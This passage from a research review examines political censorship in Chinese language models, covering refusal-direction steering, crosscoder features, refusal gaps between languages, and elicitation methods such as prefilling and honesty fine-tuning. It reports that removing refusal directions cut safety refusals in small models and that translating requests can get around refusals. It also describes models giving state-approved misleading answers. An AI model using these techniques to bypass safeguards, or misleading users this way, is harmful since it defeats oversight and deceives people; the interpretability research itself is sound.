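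Frank also tested whether one model's political direction works in another. Qwen3-8B's direction had a cosine of 0.004 with GLM-4-9B's own, and using it on GLM changed the number of refusals from five to four out of 48. Frank concludes that each developer's training produces its own arrangement. But a direction copied across without translation would be expected to fail even if both models organised political topics identically, because the models were trained separately and the hundredth activation in one has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other.

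### Steering a larger Qwen model

Behaviour tests separability more directly than angles do. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus tried to remove political refusals from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters, and checked whether it still refused harmful requests.

They first needed a way to recognise refusals, because the model often gave approved answers that a search for stock phrases would miss. They collected five answers to each prompt and had another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, judge each one. The judge counted state-aligned narratives, changes of subject and missing information as refusals, along with open ones. More probable answers received more weight, and the weights added up to 1:

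refusal score = weight of answers judged refusals − weight of all other answers

If the five answers had equal weight and the judge marked three as refusals, the score would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Any prompt with a score above zero counted as refused. The paper says the model always output its most likely next word. If so, the five answers would be nearly identical, and averaging them would mainly even out inconsistencies in the judge.

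To compute the direction, García-Ferrero and colleagues compared 1,497 political prompts with 3,712 others, including mathematics problems, programming tasks and everyday conversation. They gave less weight to numbers in the activations that vary a lot among prompts the model answers. For example, if two numbers both differ by 2 between refused and answered prompts, but their variances among answered prompts are 4 and 1, dividing each difference by its variance gives 0.5 and 2. The second number then counts four times as much in the direction. They then subtracted a small amount of the direction at each of 16 layers.

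The political test had 340 prompts. For harmful requests they used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 prompts that any model should refuse.

| Model and method | Political prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, unchanged | 92.4% | 99% |
| The same, with the method above | 23.8% | 99% |
| The same, with a plain difference of averages | 58.8% | 92% |
| 4 billion, reasoning model, unchanged | 81.5% | 98% |
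| The same, with the method above | 34.7% | 78% |
| 4 billion, chat model, unchanged | 89.1% | 99% |
| The same, with the method above | 32.7% | 55% |

Removing the direction from the 80-billion-parameter model cut political refusals from 314 to 81 of the 340 prompts, without reducing refusals of harmful requests. This is better evidence that the two kinds of refusal can be separated than a cosine near zero, because it measures what the model does. However, this was the only one of eight variants tried on this model that kept all of the safety refusals. With the other seven, the model refused between 81 and 92 per cent of harmful prompts. Separating the two kinds of refusal therefore depends on how carefully researchers choose the direction.

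Both smaller models lost many of their safety refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a small model represents all refusals in much the same way, while a large one has room to keep them distinct. This is plausible but untested, because they compared only one large model with two small ones. The three models also differ in design, and each received a different strength of steering.

The political prompts make the fall in refusals from 92 to 24 per cent harder to interpret. They appear to come from the collection that Naseh and colleagues rejected because it contained harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent reasonable for this set, since some prompts encourage insurrection or acts with severe legal consequences. The steered model refused less often than that, so by their standard it probably answered some prompts it should have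 declined. This wouldn't show up in the JailbreakBench results, because that benchmark's prompts cover other kinds of harm, such as fraud.

Steering also considerably lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions, from 76.9 to 67.7 per cent, even though the edit was supposed to affect only politics. The model's results in mathematics and programming barely changed.

When the researchers added the direction instead of subtracting it, the model refused nearly 50 per cent of questions about politics in countries other than China, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, up from 25 per cent. This had little effect on general prompts. Adding the direction more strongly raised the refusal rate on the political questions to 72 per cent, but attempts to reach 100 per cent made the model refuse most prompts of every kind. The direction therefore seems to cover political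 questions broadly, even though most of the refused examples used to compute it were about China.

García-Ferrero and colleagues used the same judge to help define the direction and to decide whether steering had worked. The judge checked for refusals and evasions, not errors, so a confident mistake would have counted as a success. Their results show that the model became more willing to discuss these topics, but they did not measure whether its answers were accurate.

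### A feature found by comparing models

The methods described so far start from prompts that researchers already believe are sensitive. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead compared the activations of whole models to find where they differ. Bricken works at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and Jiralerspong took part in its fellowship programme.

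The researchers ran Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same ordinary web pages and conversations and collected 100 million pairs of activations. They then trained a crosscoder to rebuild both models' activations from a single set of features. Each feature is a direction that is active on only some texts and ideally matches one recognisable idea. The researchers reserved 5 per cent of the features for Qwen and 5 per cent for Llama to capture patterns found in only one model. Both models could use the rest.

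One of Qwen's own features tracked agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, changing the steering strength changed how closely the answers aligned with the Party, as rated by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the answers stayed coherent. The same feature had almost no effect on Llama. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, which had no effect on Qwen. In a second comparison, a distilled model that DeepSeek had built on Qwen3-8B had a similar Party feature.

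This is the same Qwen3-8B that described Pearl Harbor in Frank's experiment. If subtracting one direction makes the model more truthful about Tiananmen, it has some knowledge of the event that it can use without the avoidance. A lack of such knowledge would then not be enough to explain why reversing another direction makes it name the wrong event. Frank's direction, or the strength of the edit, is the more likely cause. The comparison would be stronger if someone had checked the facts in both sets of answers the same way.

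The crosscoder also provides a fairer test of whether directions transfer. Jiralerspong and Bricken learned a translation between Llama's activations and Qwen's. When they translated a flattery direction found in Llama, it made Qwen flatter the user too. The Party feature didn't transfer to Llama even with a translation. That supports Frank's conclusion that political directions are specific to particular models, though Llama may have had no habit of giving approved answers for the feature to trigger.

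Jiralerspong and Bricken were looking for ideological features because of earlier research. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The Party feature appeared in every training run of the crosscoder, but narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad appeared in only some. The researchers make no claim about where the features came from. Qwen could have acquired its Party feature from Chinese text in pretraining, from political examples in post-training, or from both.

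### Whether the knowledge stays in place

Frank concludes that post-training leaves a model's knowledge in place and mainly teaches it a policy for using that knowledge, which Frank calls "routing". Two findings give this idea some support. Yi-1.5-9B distinguishes political prompts without avoiding them, and some models, such as the distilled model that Cyberey and Evans steered, become more informative after an edit.

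The follow-up study suggests that this policy isn't stored in one place. Frank looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In Qwen3-8B, one of the ten heads tested seemed to start the process leading to refusal, but swapping its activations between sensitive and ordinary prompts accounted for only about 1 per cent of the measured difference. In a similar test of safety refusals in Phi-4-mini, scored by human raters, the model still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests when the most important head was disabled, but refused only eight when ten heads across several layers were disabled. Many components can therefore produce a behaviour that follows a single direction in the activations, so the ease of steering a model along that direction doesn't mean that training changed only a small part of it.

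A model that becomes more willing to answer does not necessarily know the answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they weakened it, the model tried to supply the text but made up the words in most cases. Political refusals could likewise cover both subjects a model knows well and subjects it hardly knows.

Frank's claim is also about what post-training changes in a model, but none of these experiments measured such a change. That would require testing the same model before and after post-training, whereas Frank compared finished models from different companies. If post-training had weakened some facts about Tiananmen without erasing them, the finished model might still give a partly correct answer after ablation, and we could mistake this for intact knowledge.

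Better evidence that knowledge survives comes from experiments that checked specific facts, such as those on R1 and Qwen3-32B described earlier. They support a narrower claim than Frank's, that these models retain many facts they normally withhold. They don't show that post-training left everything else unchanged. A model trained on thousands of approved answers may learn to state their content as fact, as well as when to give them, and Qwen3 models with their refusals ablated still make false statements. Alibaba has released some of its models in both pretrained and finished form. Asking both versions about the same checked facts, and ablating the finished one at a = 1, would show how much knowledge was lost and how much was only withheld.

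## The same questions in other languages

Translating a question changes its words but not the facts an honest answer needs. If a model avoids questions about Tiananmen in English, Chinese and Farsi, it is responding to the topic's meaning. If it avoids them only in Chinese, the trigger is narrower, and a user can get around it by switching languages.

Researchers have found that political refusals carry over between languages in some models but not in others. DeepSeek-R1 avoids most of its forbidden questions even in Farsi, a language that probably played little part in its political training. But several models, including one from Microsoft, answer every question in English and refuse some in Chinese. Much of the Chinese text that models learn from is censored, so a gap between languages can arise without any political post-training.

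### Refusals in Chinese and English

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. The subjects range from the mass detentions in Xinjiang to a boycott of the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, and counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable".

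In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. On 30 milder questions, such as one about China's charity law, the two groups differed much less, so a general weakness in the Chinese models can't explain the result. ChatGLM may have refused less often because the version tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu add that its academic origins could also explain the low rate.

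Pan and Xu then asked the questions in English, leaving out Ernie Bot. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause of the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused far less in English. They did refuse less, but the drop was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training text alone can't account for the refusals.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Chinese developers probably use more Chinese text in pretraining than American ones do, and that text could also influence their models' English answers. The Chinese and English versions of a question also don't always match. Pan and Xu ask in Chinese about the "June Fourth incident", but in English about the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". Another question refers to "internet commentators" in Chinese but to "the 50 Cent Party", a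 mocking name for people paid to defend the government online, in English. The blunter English wording could have raised the English refusal rate and made the language gap look smaller than it is.

The English comparison also covers only refusals. In Chinese, about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, and one Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. A model that refuses less often in English might instead be giving more inaccurate answers.

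### DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, Korean and Farsi

Naseh and colleagues took the 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoids, had GPT-4o translate them into three other languages, and gave R1 the translations. The last column of the table below converts their percentages into numbers of prompts.

| Language | Prompts avoided | Of these, open refusals |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | about 270 |
| Chinese | 99.57% | about 2 |
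| Korean | 81.34% | 0 |
| Farsi | 61.16% | about 5 |

The English figure is 100 per cent because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 avoided in English. A second English run would be a better baseline, and might be slightly lower, since a model's replies vary from run to run. The selection also excluded any question that R1 answers in English but avoids in Chinese, so this test can't show whether R1 is stricter in Chinese. It could be only slightly stricter, since R1 also avoided nearly all of the 2,880 English questions that the researchers hadn't selected in this way.

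Some of the drop in Korean and Farsi may come from the translation. Most of the prompts were social media posts, and slang or sarcasm that made a post sensitive in English could easily have disappeared. Even so, R1 avoided three in five prompts in Farsi. DeepSeek describes R1 as optimised for Chinese and English and hasn't said which languages its political training examples were in. If nearly all of them were in Chinese and English, the avoidance has spread well beyond those languages, though not completely.

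R1's officially approved answers carried over to other languages far better than its refusals did. It openly declined about 270 of the prompts in English but almost none in the other languages, where it gave the official line instead. Counting refusals alone would wrongly suggest that R1's avoidance was confined to English.

### Models that refuse only in Chinese

Frank compared English and Chinese prompts in smaller models. The English set had 32 prompts on eight topics, at four levels of harshness from neutral to provocative. The Chinese set had 16 prompts on the same topics, but only at the two harshest levels.

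| Model | Refused in English (of 32) | Refused in Chinese (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 (Zhipu) | 0 | 3 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 0 | 3 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 2 | 1 |

GLM-Z1 is the clearest case. According to Frank, it answered all 32 English prompts accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Since the model had supplied the facts in English, missing knowledge can't explain the refusals.

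The numbers are very small, and another count in the same paper gives GLM-Z1 and Phi-4 four refusals each instead of three. If language made no difference and three responses happened to differ between languages, all three refusals would be in Chinese one time in eight. Four of the six models with no English refusals had some in Chinese, which is more persuasive. The other two, newer Qwen models that the table leaves out, refused nothing in either language and gave official positions instead. The rise in Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 12.5 to 25 per cent is less informative. It refused four prompts in each language, so the rise may come entirely from leaving out the milder prompts.

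Phi-4's refusals rose exactly as much as GLM-Z1's when the questions were in Chinese. Microsoft did not build Phi-4 for China's political rules, so a rise in Chinese is weak evidence that those rules caused it. Frank argues that political refusals can still be told apart from cautious ones, because Chinese models refuse even neutral questions while Phi-4 refuses only harsh ones, as a cautious model might. But the Chinese-language set contains no neutral questions, and GLM-Z1 answered all the neutral ones in English, so this argument doesn't distinguish GLM-Z1 from Phi-4.

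Ordinary caution about politics could explain some of Phi-4's refusals. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports a test in which mostly American models refused 34 per cent of requests for politically critical material about countries that punish such criticism, and 14 per cent of those about countries that permit it.

Human raters also read 32 Chinese-language responses from each of four models. GLM-4, made by a company under the Chinese mandate, was much more informative in Chinese than Microsoft's Phi-4. The raters judged 88 per cent of GLM-4's responses accurate, but only 34 per cent of Phi-4's, and found 59 per cent of Phi-4's evasive. DeepSeek's distilled model refused none of the prompts in this sample, but 78 per cent of its responses followed the Party's line.

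Larger models show the same gap. In March 2025, a developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests, including one for an essay on censorship under China's Great Firewall. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less likely to comply in Chinese than in English. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied with most requests in English but only about half in Chinese.

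R1 1776, the version of R1 that Perplexity had retrained to answer political questions, also refused many of the Chinese requests. The retraining may have worked less well in Chinese, even though Perplexity had used prompts in several languages. But if xlr8harder used Perplexity's API before the company fixed its 8-bit version, quantization may have brought those refusals back.

### Official positions in several languages

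Refusals are only part of mandated avoidance, so other researchers have measured how favourable the answers are to China. In October 2026 Ozerov, of the testing company Vals AI, published results from hundreds of questions in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The study covered Chinese and American models and a few from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea. Some questions were factual, and others called for opinions or value judgements. Each response counted towards a score from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). Responses counted as pro-China if they agreed with official positions, described the government favourably or sided with its authority, and mixed answers scored 0.

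Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. This fits the idea that something common to all models produces a modest gap and Chinese developers' training widens it, although the larger differences may also arise because Chinese developers use more Chinese text.

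Ozerov suggests another explanation, that a model uses the language of a question to guess what kind of answer the user expects. Ozerov tested this by telling models that a company in a particular country was using them. Some models became more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China rather than the United States. The language may therefore act partly as a clue to the model's audience. If a developer trained a model to follow the mandate for Chinese users, the model might learn to treat Chinese text as a sign of such a user.

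A model can be biased even if its answers differ little between languages. Waight and colleagues' *Model Audit* put 828 questions about six countries to nine recent models in English and Chinese, and had other models judge which of the two answers was more favourable to the country. All nine were more favourable to China in Chinese. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was judged more favourable in only 59 per cent of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. One of them described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

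To compare models as well as languages, the same team's *Cross-Model Audit* treats each model in each language as a separate competitor. It uses a standard formula for ranking players from the results of their matches:

odds that A's answer is more favourable than B's = strength of A ÷ strength of B

The researchers compared different models in the same language and the same model in different languages, which put all 18 competitors on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages. Its odds were about 40 times those of an average model, so it would come out as more pro-China in about 40 of every 41 comparisons with one. Measuring only the gap between languages would have ranked it among the less affected models.

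The same problem may explain why two reports found almost no gap between languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested five Chinese models on ten falsehoods that pro-China and state media sources had spread in 2025, and found nearly identical behaviour in English and Mandarin. Reporters Without Borders, in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and got almost the same refusals and official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. If a chatbot gives the official line nearly every time, its answers can't become much more favourable in Chinese. Filters like those Ablove and colleagues found in Chinese services could also have made the languages look more alike.

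On broader questions, language can matter more than the developer. Han and Liu gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. Pan and Xu found that refusals varied more by model than by language. General opinions may therefore come mostly from the training text in each language, and refusals more from what the developer did after training on that text.

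### Censored text in pretraining

The best evidence that pretraining alone can produce a language gap comes from an experiment by Waight and colleagues, who gave Llama-2-13b extra pretraining on state-scripted news. For comparison, they trained some copies on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and others on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then had the same standard post-training in English. None of the copies learned to refuse political questions, so any change in their answers must have come from the documents.

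All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied this and called China a democracy. The ordinary web pages did not change its answer.

The effect was strongest in Chinese but also reached other languages, especially those that share written characters with Simplified Chinese. Among these, Traditional Chinese changed most, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. R1's results partly fit this pattern, since it avoided more prompts in Korean than in Farsi. Pretraining could therefore have contributed to this difference, but so could R1's weaker command of Farsi.

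The experiment probably exaggerates how much a given amount of state media would affect a Chinese model. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese, so the new documents made up a large share of its Chinese training text. But commercial models have evidently learned from such material too. When given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, several OpenAI and Anthropic models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* mentions a smaller sign of the same influence, which is that GPT-4o stores "socialism with Chinese characteristics" as a single unit of text. This suggests the phrase was very common in the text OpenAI used.

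Only 12 per cent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state media came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of this material.

Similar gaps appear for countries whose governments don't regulate the models. Waight and colleagues tested GPT and Claude models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's main language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it would be hard to explain by post-training for 37 separate governments.

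Comparing the two Chinese scripts avoids some of the problems of translation. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where far less text is censored, mostly use Traditional ones. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* gives an example of ChatGPT describing the Uyghurs differently in the two scripts. Ozerov also found slightly more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese. However, the script is also a clue to where the user lives, so this comparison can't show whether the answers differ because of the training text or because the model is adjusting to the likely audience.

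All of this evidence concerns favourable answers, so it doesn't explain refusals in a set phrase.

### One safety direction in many languages

Refusals of harmful requests seem to depend less on language than these results might suggest. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into other languages, for a total of 14. They computed a refusal direction from the English prompts, using the method from the previous section, and removed it while the models processed the other languages. This stopped nearly all refusals in those languages too. Directions computed from other languages in which the models had learned to refuse also worked across languages.

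Models still refuse harmful requests more often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in some languages, which helps to explain why translating a harmful request can get a model to comply. The same direction can produce refusals in every language, but a request in some languages is less likely to activate it.

Political refusals could work the same way. GLM-Z1 might use one refusal mechanism in both languages but activate it for Tiananmen only in Chinese, so the gap in its refusals is not evidence that political training is shallower than safety training. Researchers could test this by computing a political direction from Chinese prompts and adding it while the model answers in English. If GLM-Z1 then refused the English questions, it would have the same mechanism available in both languages. Approved answers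 need a separate test, because a model can give the official line without using its refusal direction.

### Separating pretraining from post-training

To tell which stage of training caused a difference between languages, researchers need models that share pretraining but differ in later training. Comparing languages in a single finished model can't show this.

SpeechMap, a non-profit project by xlr8harder, gave several DeepSeek models 50 China-sensitive questions in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. An AI model sorted the replies into complete answers, evasions and refusals. According to China Media Project, DeepSeek-V3 gave complete answers to 52 per cent of the Chinese questions, the first R1 to 30 per cent and R1-0528 to 2 per cent, or one question. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the first R1. China Media Project gives no Finnish results, so it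 is unclear whether the restriction applied only to Chinese or to every language except English.

All three models started from the same pretrained model, so the censored text in its training data can't explain why the later models gave far fewer complete answers in Chinese. Unless DeepSeek did further pretraining between versions, the change must have come from post-training. This is the strongest evidence that post-training can make avoidance depend on language, though it comes from 50 questions graded by one AI judge.

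R1-0528 also gave formulaic answers in Chinese on subjects that the mandate doesn't obviously cover. It answered in detail when asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, but its answer in Chinese was that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. Chinese news covers American politics at length, so a lack of Chinese text on the subject is unlikely to be the cause.

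A fuller test would measure a pretrained model and its finished version in both languages:

gap added by post-training = (finished model in Chinese − finished model in English) − (pretrained model in Chinese − pretrained model in English)

Suppose the pretrained model gives the official position in 30 per cent of its Chinese answers and 20 per cent of its English ones, and post-training raises those figures to 90 and 50 per cent. Post-training has then widened the gap between the languages by 30 points, from 10 to 40. It has also raised the English figure by 30 points, which can't be seen from the gap alone.

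Researchers could run this test on the Qwen models that Alibaba has released in both forms. They would first have to fine-tune the pretrained versions on a small set of non-political examples to make them answer questions reliably.

Researchers could also train a model to avoid political questions themselves. Naseh and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a small Qwen model avoid most questions about Taiwan. Researchers could repeat this with a Llama model, using only English examples, and then ask it about Taiwan in Chinese, Korean and Farsi. This would show how far political training spreads between languages when the pretraining text stays the same.

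## Qwen's move from refusals to approved answers

A model can stop refusing political questions without becoming more candid. In a test by Frank, the two newest of Alibaba's Qwen models tested refused none of 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, and an automated judge gave their answers the highest possible score for repeating the official line. An older Qwen model refused a quarter of the same prompts. However, the samples are small, and Qwen models were already giving mostly approved answers in 2024.

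Developers have built more than 300,000 derivatives of these models, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). A developer who checks a Qwen model only for refusals could easily conclude that it has no political restrictions.

### One question, two responses

When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, it gave an approved answer, saying that the government was committed to protecting them. In another experiment, the researchers used a prepared text in which an imaginary censored AI refuses to answer the same question and suggests talking about "something more positive".

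A user who gets the refusal learns nothing about the Uyghurs but can tell that the question went unanswered, while one who gets the approved answer may not look any further. Researchers can find many refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", but to check the approved answer they have to know what happened in Xinjiang.

### Three generations of Qwen

Frank gave the models two harshly worded prompts in Chinese on each of eight topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored every answer for official framing, from 1 for a neutral answer with established facts to 5 for Party talking points that denied such facts. The average excluded refusals.

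| Model | Released | Refused (of 16) | Average score of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Frank concludes that Qwen's developers have replaced refusals with official framing. But refusals rose before they fell, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripts that the judge also tagged as resembling refusals. If we count those as refusals, Qwen3.5-9B refused two prompts and Qwen3-8B refused four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

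The rise in the scores also depends on very few answers. In total, Qwen2.5-7B's 15 answers fell ten points short of the maximum, and Qwen3-8B's 12 answers fell two points short. An average can also change because a model starts answering questions it used to refuse.

Another of Frank's tests shows how unreliable small samples can be. It measured how much more often models censored their responses to prompts about China than to matched prompts about Western countries. With eight prompts of each kind, the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 88 percentage points, but with 32 it was 9. Baidu's ERNIE censored the Western prompts more often by 50 points in the smaller sample, but censored the prompts about China more often by 74 points in the larger one. For this reason, Frank calls the Qwen series a suggestive trend.

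Human raters found official framing in 30 of Qwen2.5-7B's 32 responses to the Chinese prompts. In even earlier tests, described by Willison (2024), Leonard Lin found that Qwen2 refused over 80 per cent less often in Chinese than in English. Its Chinese replies varied in tone and sometimes contained "indignant nationalist propaganda".

Qwen models have probably given mostly approved answers in Chinese since at least 2024, and Qwen3-8B's refusals may have been a temporary exception. In English, Qwen models may really have moved away from refusals, because Qwen2 refused more often than in Chinese and the Qwen3.5 models refused none of Frank's 32 English prompts.

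China's technical standard, which limits refusals of ordinary questions, took effect between the releases of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The timing is consistent with the standard having led Alibaba to change its training, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### How automated judges err

Nobody has checked Qwen3.5's perfect scores against human ratings. Frank did compare human and automated judges on 96 answers from the ablation experiments. The human rater labelled about 16 per cent of them evasive, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 per cent for Gemini.

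Gemini flagged 43 answers as evasive, but the human agreed on only 14. The human rated about half of the other 29 partly factual and about a fifth fully accurate. Gemini's mistakes were nearly all false alarms, since it missed at most one or two of the answers that the human called evasive. Agreement was much higher, at 87.5 per cent, when Frank sorted the answers into three groups: invented, refused and everything else.

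A judge that mistakes incomplete answers for political ones could have raised the scores of every Qwen generation. That error alone is unlikely to explain a score of 5, because the same judge gave the models about 1 on matched Western subjects, such as the 1970 shootings of student protesters at Kent State University. Frank's set contained no Chinese versions of the Western prompts, so language may account for part of the difference.

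Judges can also favour models similar to themselves. In the forum post *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, the judge rated OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the least biased model, which the post attributes to the two being closely related.

Human raters disagree too, especially about evasion. On the Chinese responses, two raters had a kappa of 0.79 for official framing and 0.40 for evasion. Kappa is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. People can apparently recognise propaganda fairly consistently but find it harder to agree on whether an answer avoids the question.

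### Larger tests of newer models

The German company Aleph Alpha published a much larger test, *Training on the party line*, on 28 September 2026. According to a Czech article, Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the company hand-picked 967 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship, and put them to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The company's automated grader rated between 17 and 41 per cent of their answers as balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

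Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70 per cent of the questions, and Mistral Small, from France, to 92 per cent. Neither developer trains its models to meet the Chinese mandate, so Claude's score suggests that an answer can fail this test for other reasons. Aleph Alpha also sells AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign systems, which gives it a commercial interest in making Chinese models look bad. But it has published its method and sample answers, so others can check the grading.

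DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, so any move away from refusals is not common to all Chinese developers. DeepSeek may have moved towards refusals, since R1 gave approved answers to most of the prompts it avoided answering directly. However, the two tests used different questions.

Qwen 3.6 gave an approved answer even when asked about censorship in the United States. It began with a fairly balanced description, then ended by defending China's management of the internet as a source of social stability and national security. CEIAS found that some Chinese models do this when asked about human rights or opposition movements in other countries, and sometimes stop discussing the other country altogether.

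Qwen can also give approved answers to mild questions about China. For China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers asked a Qwen model about China's international reputation and forced its reasoning trace to begin as a list of instructions it had learned about China. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that one instruction was to keep the answer positive. Such a rule would produce approved answers rather than refusals. However, the list may not match Alibaba's training, because the forced opening assumed that such instructions existed and the model could have invented them.

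Aleph Alpha also found the Party line in 17 per cent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. About 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in its post-training data came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Aleph Alpha blames these examples, and Naseh and colleagues' experiment with ten Taiwan examples makes that plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the model without the DeepSeek and Qwen examples. Approved answers don't always pass to a derived model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the camps.

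On 2 October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. CBS summarises the findings by saying Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". A model that denies an event may still have learned about it, although its answers could easily give users the impression that it hasn't.

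### Recovering facts from two Qwen3 models

Casademunt and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models' knowledge of subjects like these. The models were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller reasoning model that can also process images. The tests used the 90 questions and more than 1,500 checked facts described earlier. The original set of 100 questions had between two and ten on each of the 12 topics.

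Each model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash rated each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded which of the listed facts the answer mentioned or contradicted. The researchers then repeated the test with several methods for getting a model to answer honestly.

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Told the model to be honest or to act as a neutral encyclopedia | Effect differed greatly between the two models |
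| Started answer | Supplied the first words of the model's reply | Fewer refusals and more true facts, but also more falsehoods from the 8B model |
| User's side | Had the model continue the user's message | Less honest than the unaltered model |
| Plain text | Had the model continue a document with no chat formatting | One of the most effective methods |
| Examples | Put 16 unrelated questions with correct answers before the sensitive one | One of the most effective methods |
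| Refusal removal | Used versions with the refusal direction removed | Not among the most effective methods |
| Steering | Added a direction associated with honesty to the activations | Not among the most effective methods |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Trained the model on honest replies about unrelated subjects | The most facts from the 8B model, by a wide margin |

In the plain-text method, Qwen3-32B continued a prepared text that included a censored AI's refusal and broke off where an unbiased AI was about to answer. The model often continued with truthful statements. It also wrote falsehoods, but usually presented them as what a censored AI would say, so it could tell truthful answers from censored ones.

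Having the model continue the user's message worked much less well. It led Qwen3-32B to mention the restrictions on the Uyghur language, but such successes were rare. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words, while Qwen3-32B often finished the user's message and then wrote another censored answer.

The 16 examples made the models more truthful, but so did ordinary chat questions and answers, so the examples worked partly for a reason that has little to do with honesty. A longer conversation may be enough to weaken the avoidance, though using more than 16 examples did not help further. Similarly, Ozerov found that Chinese models typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often when they ran inside software for coding agents. Such software usually adds a lot of text to the prompt, which might have the same effect as a longer conversation.

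### From 26 to 73 per cent

The researchers used two kinds of example for honesty fine-tuning. In one, the model replied honestly despite instructions to deceive the user. In the other, it admitted that its previous reply had been deceptive. None of the examples concerned the censored topics.

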